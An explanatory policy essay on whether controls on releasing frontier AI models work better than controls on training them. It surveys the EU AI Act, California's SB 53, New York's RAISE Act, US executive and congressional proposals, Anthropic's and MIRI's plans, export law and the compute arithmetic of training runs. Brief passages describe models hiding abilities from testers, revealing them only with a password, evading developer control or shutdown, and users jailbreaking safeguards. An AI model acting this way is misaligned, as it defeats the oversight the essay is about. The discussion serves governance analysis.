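# Restricting the Release of Dangerous AI Models Compared with Restricting Their Development

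## Where controls can apply, from training to published weights

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some can now find and exploit flaws in computer systems so well that their developers and some governments want to limit who gets them or how fast anyone builds them. A development control is a rule on whether, how or how fast a developer may train a model. A release control governs whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards the developer provides access to a trained model outside the company.

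Whether restricting release works better than restricting development depends on three questions. The first is which rule outsiders can more easily check and enforce. The second is whether developers would keep a reciprocal release commitment, a promise to withhold a model if rivals do the same, under competitive pressure. The third is how much either rule can achieve once somebody publishes a comparable model for anyone to download, since nobody can recall those copies.

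### Six stages of one model

A company might train a general-purpose model that turns out to be very good at hacking, able to find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little help. Control over the model depends mostly on who has its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model, while everyone else has to ask someone with a copy for access.

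| Stage | Who holds the weights | Who can use the model | What an outsider can see | What people can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developer | Researchers, for tests | Data centres and their power supply | Nearly everything: the developer can stop the run |
| Post-training | Developer | Researchers and invited testers | What the developer discloses | The developer can retrain or shelve the model |
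| Internal use | Developer | Employees, and other AI systems in the company | What the developer discloses | Access, but not the work the model has already done |
| Restricted release | Developer | Selected outside customers | That the model exists, and what those customers report | Access, but not harm already done |
| General release | Developer | Any customer | The model's behaviour, which anyone can test | Access, but not harm already done |
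| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with enough hardware | The weights, but not what people do with them | Almost nothing |

In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and code. The scale of this work is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), whereas a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Enforcing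 a rule on training therefore means monitoring far fewer sites than enforcing a rule on running models. But compute only loosely indicates how dangerous a model will be, and nobody knows before training how well it will hack. Measuring a data centre's electricity use also doesn't reliably show an outsider what kind of work its chips are doing.

Post-training turns the raw model into one that follows instructions and works through long tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A model trained on programming and security problems can gain much of its hacking skill at this stage. Developers also add safeguards to stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks. They train it to refuse and add other safeguards outside the weights. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 2*, an article from the Centre for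 Future Generations, a European think tank, describes two of these, system prompts (hidden instructions that accompany every request) and filters that screen inputs and outputs. Users can sometimes get round both with carefully worded prompts. According to a November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers respond by layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

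Part of this protection is missing during training. In October 2026, OpenAI explained in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have finished their safety training, which is one reason the company isolates them. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would be a development control, but it would apply partway through training and would not restrict the decision to start.

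Testing during and after this stage shows whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a preset level of dangerous ability at which stricter rules apply. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. Unlike compute, a capability threshold measures the abilities people fear. The drawback is that testers can find a dangerous ability only after the model has it.

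Once the results look good enough, employees start giving the model real work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this stage as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it performs tasks and generates value. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they may let a model execute code or launch training runs. OpenAI staff can connect an internally used model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese news summary of the company's own account.

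Outsiders see very little of how companies use their models internally. Users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors examine a product on the market, but Kwon and Casper find no equivalent for a model that stays inside the company. In April 2025, the evaluation group Apollo Research wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still found limited outside oversight of models that automate AI research. Apollo is now one of four organisations with assessors inside OpenAI, but none of them can read the company's Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). A model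 may therefore have access to conversations that its assessors cannot read. The company can withdraw a model from internal use at any time, but by then the model may already have helped to design its successor.

Restricted release gives selected outsiders access while the developer keeps the weights. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 this way, with customers approved one by one, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. General release gives any customer access through a product or programming interface. There are gradations between the two, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual, gated and hosted access among the strategies that different levels of risk may call for. In all of these, the hacking model stays on machines the developer controls, so the developer can read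 logs, close a suspicious account, tighten a filter or shut the service down, but it cannot retrieve an attack that a customer has already written with the model's help.

A developer loses that control when it releases a model's weights openly. Barnett puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it without the filters that were on the developer's servers. According to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, nobody can contain such a model after release. Misuse also becomes harder to prevent and trace, according to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* as summarised in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Theft of the weights can have the same effects without any announcement.

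### Verification and enforcement

A rule at any stage needs verification, which lets an outside party check that the developer is complying, and enforcement, which prevents or punishes breaches. Between states, enforcement ranges from diplomatic pressure through sanctions to war. Some enforcement can also be built into hardware. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that need a licence before they perform certain computations, so that the check would come before a breach. Without something like this, there is a detection delay, the time between a breach and its discovery by the other parties, and a party that cheats can use that time to get ahead.

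Proving that something did not happen is much harder than proving that it did. A state can open one data centre to inspectors and keep another hidden. Barnett applies the same reasoning to deletion. If the developer became alarmed by its hacking model and erased it, ordinary training would already have spread many instances of the weights across many chips and saved numerous intermediate versions. The developer would also be better placed than any thief to keep a secret copy. It could stop using the model, but a rival government would have no way to confirm the deletion, even if the developer had been honest. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and classes the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, as well as its release, as almost impossible to reverse.

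### Who does the harm

The risk at each stage depends on who is doing the harm. Misuse by outsiders, such as a ransomware gang using the model to break into hospitals, increases with access. It hardly arises before release unless the model is stolen. Under restricted release, it stays small if the developer chooses its customers well. Under general release, limiting it depends on the safeguards, and under open-weight release, it depends largely on who has the hardware and the motive.

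A model can itself cause harm much earlier. One that practises hacking during training may attack the systems around it, and release controls cannot stop this because it requires no customer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during research because it cannot yet count on alignment, meaning models acting as their developers intend. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outsiders get it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, also distinguishes misuse from loss of control. He ties misuse to the quality and testing of safeguards, and loss of control to careful training, how well developers can look inside a model, and their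 willingness to hold it back.

The danger may also come from the developer itself, or from a state with power over it. An employee could use the internal version to attack a competitor. A company could keep the best hacking tool in the world for itself, and a government could demand it for its spies. Release controls can make this worse because they leave the ability with the company and whomever it favours. Publishing the weights gives others the same ability, which on this point favours open release, even though it helps the ransomware gang more than any other option does. A development control denies the ability to everyone who obeys it, but a state that exempted its own secret projects would still have it, and Barnett warns that states may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes.

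### The first case for each approach

One argument for controlling release is that no company can sell a model to the public in secret, so regulators and rivals learn of a general release when it happens. A release rule can also be based on tests of a finished model, while a training rule has to rely on forecasts. Controlling release also leaves research free, including research on defences. Amodei wants legislation that would slow frontier AI development, but he calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

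Advocates of development control answer that a model cannot be stolen, misused or published if it was never trained. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* describes a laboratory that finds its new model dangerous in testing and shelves it, as a release rule would require. Someone could still steal the model or deploy it by accident, and the article cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as a precedent. Testing before release can also miss abilities, because some appear only in use and a sufficiently advanced model may recognise a test and hide what it can do.

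The main drawback of this approach is its breadth. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could, either as it is or after modification, cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to develop a system that can. A ban based on that definition has to cover far more than the obviously dangerous models. Barnett also expects that restraining progress for more than a few months would require limits on some AI research, so a serious development rule would have to restrict research that a release rule leaves free.

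Harack and colleagues accept part of both arguments. Rules near the start of the chain from training to use can shape the industry more powerfully than later rules, but they are too blunt to solve every problem. In their hacking example, a security professional with permission to test a bank's systems (a "white hat") and a criminal (a "black hat") may ask a model the same question, and nothing in the question reveals which of them is asking. A rule on training can only allow hacking skills to both or deny them to both, whereas a rule on release might limit those skills to people who can show that they do defensive work. That is possible only while the developer keeps the weights private, because nobody can screen the users of a downloaded model.

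The bluntness of training controls matters less when few people have a legitimate use for the ability being restricted. Harack and colleagues say that strict control over training could prevent anyone from creating models with robust chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. They also see later stages as a chance to check earlier ones. If a rule forbids certain data in training, testers can later look for abilities that the model could have learned only from that data. However, a developer might defeat this test by training the model to reveal those abilities only when given a password.

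## What laws and government proposals restrict

In the laws that Europe and the United States have passed, release is the main event that triggers a developer's obligations. These laws require large developers to assess and document their models and to report accidents. Some duties apply before release, during internal use or even training, but none of the laws sets a size or level of ability above which a company may not train a model. Several proposals made since the summer of 2026 would also give governments power over training, and some of them come from Anthropic, one of the companies they would bind.

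### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 3 defines this as first supplying the model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. The preamble lists libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of doing this, so general release and open-weight release both count. Restricted release to customers in the EU probably counts too, since the definition sets no minimum number of customers.

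The Act puts heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has this risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. They can know this before training ends because, according to the preamble, companies plan their compute far enough ahead. The Commission may therefore hear of a large training run during the run, but the Act gives it no power to forbid it.

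The law is unclear about models used only inside the company that developed them. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The preamble adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model used in purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential for supplying a product or service to others or affect people's rights. A company that trained a powerful hacking model and kept it for its own research would seem to be exempt. Its case for exemption would be weaker if the model wrote the code for a commercial product or helped to train its successor, because a regulator could call that work essential to the product. Once a model reaches the market, the developer must also assess risks that arose during its development. A company can avoid most of the chapter's duties by never supplying the model to anyone, even if using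 the model internally is dangerous.

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and its full powers over general-purpose models date from August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the weights are already public, withdrawing the model would only stop the developer from distributing more copies. The Act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

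### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, whether through an interface or as downloadable weights. A company can still bring in outside testers without this counting as deployment.

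SB 53 covers internal use more explicitly than the EU Act does. The framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed causes, such as a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

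Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can use the law to stop a model. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can punish the company for breaking or misdescribing it. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, takes this as a sign that companies will write one document to comply with the law and work from another. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

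New York's RAISE Act might have become the first American law to forbid the release of some AI models. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the basis of agreed amendments, which removed this prohibition, the bill's only restriction on release, and brought the text close to California's SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

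### The federal order of June 2026

The United States has no single comprehensive federal law on the use, development or deployment of AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), a law firm's overview. The main federal text is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

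Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development belongs in this class. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, which happens before the public launch. The government helps to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that its frontier-model section gives no authority to require a licence or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model.

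An earlier draft from May gave the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. By August 3 the administration had settled the details of the framework, but the official who confirmed this to reporters did not describe them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Outsiders therefore know neither the threshold nor the terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models first, and that the criteria for trusted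 partners be published.

The government has stronger tools than this order. In June 2026 it used export controls to halt access to two Anthropic models, and the company restored access on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Federal policy is formally voluntary, but officials can still use powers that Congress created for other purposes.

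### Proposals for a power to block release

The same month, Amodei proposed a binding system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to aircraft and bases the system on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei had earlier backed transparency laws such as SB 53, arguing that the risks were still too vague for stricter rules. He now argues that models with advanced hacking skills have made those risks concrete.

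Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and the report would cover any internally used model that is substantially riskier than those on sale. An independent evaluator would review each report. If the evaluation was missing or inadequate, or found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could pursue fines or a ban on releasing further models. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

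The framework also offers several ways to limit the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court, or let it intervene only after a listed violation and not on its own judgment of the risk. The second option would depend heavily on the evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for the most lenient one, and it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random in important cases. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the evaluator in that proposal could not block a release.

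In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill was narrower than the June plan had suggested. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report, the government could block the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

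California's SB 53 uses similar figures to define which risks a company has to study and report, whereas the draft bill would use these to set what the government must show before it can act. The word "imminent" makes that harder to show. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused damage or deaths on that scale. A court could still act on a forecast, but the government would have no comparable past case to cite.

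The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The ban on action by other agencies supports this view, since it might have prevented a suspension like the one in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz’s *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the bill pretty reasonable but weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns than a rival House bill. He said one reason for the weaker provisions is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those powers. Mowshowitz was harsher and thought Anthropic had put its business interests before safety. After the criticism,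 Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The rival bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the summer of 2026. Its main power, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The test is still imminent catastrophe, but the Secretary could apply it at any stage, so a government that learned of a dangerous model from an internal incident could act before the company sold it.

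In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain releases, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats won control of Congress in November. They will still need President Trump's agreement, and he favours "self-policing" by companies and signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest AI firms in September (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*).

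### Proposals that reach training and internal use

At the end of November, Amodei went further than his June plan. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out five principles for legislation that together would apply controls before a model's release. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a training run, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop companies from training or deploying models beyond set levels of capability until safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on compute and would have a qualified agency set them, but he gives no values.

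Another principle is a speed limit. After a company trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next generation. The agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without people taking part. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, describes a 14-day version that Anthropic is trying on itself, partly to give human researchers time to study a new model's behaviour.

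The wait is unusual because it slows development by restricting internal use, without limiting chips or electricity. But to enforce it, an inspector would have to know which model had written a piece of code or proposed an experiment, and a company could disguise research on its next model as safety work. The rule therefore depends on another of Amodei's principles, that evaluators should have access much like an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that companies that have promised such access are not fully providing it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

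The November principles also differ from the bill that Anthropic circulated six weeks earlier. The bill would have overridden some state laws, but Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. He also wants regulators to have the power to block training, while the bill mentioned development mainly to stop other agencies from suspending it. The revised bill will be better evidence of what the company is willing to accept, because an essay doesn't commit it to specific legal language.

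Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's summary. Its criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, enter secured computer systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Models have already broken into outside systems, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on how many of these criteria a model had to meet. When Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published his principles, Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

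The most detailed text on restricting training is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition of states led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be allowed under monitoring. States would register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and keep it where inspectors could check its use. The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing models.

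A rough calculation shows how strict this cap is. For most language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Kimi K2, a downloadable model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

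The treaty would have prohibited this run, which used about three times the permitted compute. It used less than a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and about 3 percent of the amount at which SB 53 begins to apply. The existing laws use compute to pick out a few developers for closer attention, while MIRI wants a compute limit low enough that nobody can approach superintelligence by accident or by improving their methods.

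### The dispute over pre-approval

Critics of these proposals fear that making companies wait for permission would slow innovation. The June executive order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its first section, and its clause against mandatory licensing follows from that view. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 he thought these problems were reason enough not to go beyond transparency.

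He replies that the information has improved. Testers can now measure hacking skill directly, and a power limited to four risks would not affect most products. Start-ups below Anthropic's proposed spending and revenue thresholds would need no approval, and the companies above them already test their models before release, so the added burden would be mostly delay. A month of government access is short compared with the years drug regulators take, but it may seem long to a company whose rivals release new models every few months. If every frontier developer had to wait equally long, none would lose its place to another, though they could still fall behind a foreign developer outside the system.

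Another objection is that an agency that can block a product can also use that power to favour one company or punish another. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon banned it in February, a few months before the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models. Its framework tries to prevent such abuse through court review, equal treatment of models with equal abilities, and a closed list of grounds for action. Each safeguard also makes it slower or harder to stop a model that really is dangerous. Court review seems the best compromise for a planned release, where a few weeks rarely matter. It is less well suited to an emergency inside a company, unless the agency can act first and defend its decision afterwards, an option the June framework mentions.

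A licensing system needs qualified testers and agreed thresholds, but the Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's proposal would need does not yet exist. Anthropic says the same about independent evaluation in general and proposes starting with a lighter system. Mowshowitz doubts that required tests and audits would accomplish much by themselves, because the major laboratories already test their models before release. On this view, the important part of any bill is what it requires after a bad result.

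A broader objection to restricting development is that no government can do it worldwide. If the United States slowed its own companies, China could overtake them. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a pause. He still thinks American companies can tolerate some delay if Washington restricts its rivals' resources. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes his proposals for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on China's remote access to data centres and stronger protection for model weights. He also wants a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. The argument is plausible for a delay of months but weakens as the delay gets longer, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them.

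MIRI replies that the agreement should include China and that the chips should be checked, so that neither country has to trust the other. This would meet the objection if both governments signed and inspectors could find hidden data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the objection applies mainly to a pause by one country or company, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Even then, Amodei would still have his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. The dispute is therefore partly about geopolitics and partly about how dangerous the technology is.

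Release restrictions are also limited by jurisdiction. An American agency can keep a hacking model off the American market, but it cannot stop a foreign company from publishing the weights of a similar model. Governments that want to restrict downloadable models have so far relied mainly on export law.

### Laws on publishing weights

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In October 2026 it issued a draft revision that would add large AI models, with comments due by November 15. The draft's three criteria are training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size of two trillion parameters and a top-ten ranking. It exempts access through an interface, so a Chinese company could still sell access to its best model abroad but would face restrictions on transferring the model itself.

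The rule's effect depends on how its three criteria combine. If a model had to meet all three, the rule would cover very few models. Kimi K2 has about one trillion parameters in total, half the draft's threshold, and on the estimate above it used about one thirtieth of the threshold for compute. If any one criterion were enough, the ranking would probably matter most, because an efficient model can reach the top ten without being especially large. A model might also need a licence in the month it appeared but not a year later, once ten better ones existed. That would delay open-weight release rather than forbid it permanently, and the delay could still help people who need time to repair their software.

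The draft matters to other countries because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest downloadable models, and Beijing can make them stop where American and European law cannot. Beijing may be motivated more by keeping valuable technology at home than by safety, but the restriction would have much the same effect on a ransomware gang hoping to download a free hacking model. The exemption for interfaces fits either motive, since the company keeps the weights.

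American export controls have covered model weights only briefly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule did not apply to published weights, in keeping with a general principle in the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly do not cover technology or software that its owner has made available to the public without restriction. A company may therefore need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer but not to post them publicly.

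Export controls work best on goods that must cross a border and pass through a few identifiable companies, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls on them. A data centre that rents computing power to foreign customers can check who they are, although the law on remote access is less settled. Closed weights are harder to guard because a thief can copy them without taking anything through customs. The June suspension of Anthropic's models showed that the government can also use export controls to restrict access through an interface, at least when the company has offices and staff in its jurisdiction.

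Export controls work poorly once a model's weights are public. The government could change its rules so that publication counted as an export, and a domestic company would then need permission before posting a model. But the government could not retrieve copies or bind a foreign publisher. Some bills in Congress have the same limit. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, but a developer can shut down only the copies it controls. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring. This might deter companies from openly distributing tools that remove a downloaded model's refusals, but it would do little about someone who writes such a tool at home.

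In the United States, a rule requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents concern encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that source code for encryption was protected expression and that the government's licensing rule was an unlawful restraint on speech before publication. The court later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the court ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

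Weights differ from source code in ways that could weaken this protection. No person writes them, hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, and they are used mainly to make a machine do something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but applied a test that is easier for the government to meet, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government that wanted to restrict a hacking model could make a similar argument. Publishers would answer that researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing information is speech even when it is hard to read.

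No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. If it does, the form of a rule would affect how strictly courts examine it. A limit based on training compute applies regardless of what a model can output, whereas a ban on models that explain how to make a pathogen looks more like a restriction on content, which courts examine much more strictly. The capability thresholds that target danger most precisely may therefore be the hardest to defend in court when a government uses them to restrict publication. A cap on training would avoid much of this problem because it restricts the use of computers before there is anything to publish, though a company could still argue that the cap prevents it from creating speech.

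### The texts by stage

| Text | Training | Internal use | General release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Notice to the Commission at 10²⁵ FLOP | Largely exempt if purely internal | Testing and risk reduction; the Commission can order withdrawal | Same duties for systemic-risk models; existing copies stay out of reach |
| SB 53 (in force) | No limit | Regular risk summaries to the state | Published report; no power to block | Same as general release |
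| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No limit | Safety framework and incident reports | Disclosure; no power to block | Same as general release |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Voluntary talks about models in development | No rule | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No licence requirement |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework (proposal) | No power to block | Risk reports on the riskiest models | Agency or court could block or restrict | Effective only before publication |
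| Anthropic's leaked bill (draft) | Agencies other than Commerce may not suspend it | Court could suspend use in an imminent catastrophe | Court could block in an imminent catastrophe | Effective only before publication |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Emergency order | Emergency order | Emergency order | Effective only before publication |
| Amodei's November 2026 principles (proposal) | Regulators could block | Regulators could block; wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next | Regulators could block | Effective only before publication |
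| MIRI's draft treaty (proposal) | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Existing models stay in use; ban on some research | Existing models stay in use | No new models above the cap to publish |
| China's export catalogue (draft) | No limit | No rule | Interface access exempt | Restricts transfer abroad of models that meet the criteria |
| US export controls (in force) | Limits on foreign access to chips | No general rule | Government used them in June 2026 to halt two models | Published weights mostly exempt |

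## Technical studies of checking limits on training

Outsiders may be able to check a limit on training compute because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that only ASML builds the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates nearly all of them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory they use. A big cluster of these chips in a data centre also uses enough electricity and gives off enough heat for outsiders to notice.

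### The size of a training run

California's SB 53 begins to apply at 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. A more realistic rate is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could therefore finish the run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. These would draw about 29 megawatts (MW), using Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about one kilowatt per chip. The developer could also use fewer chips for longer, or divide the chips among several sites.

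| Arrangement | Total chips | Chips per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 100 days | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 1 site, 300 days | 9,600 | 9,600 | 10 MW |
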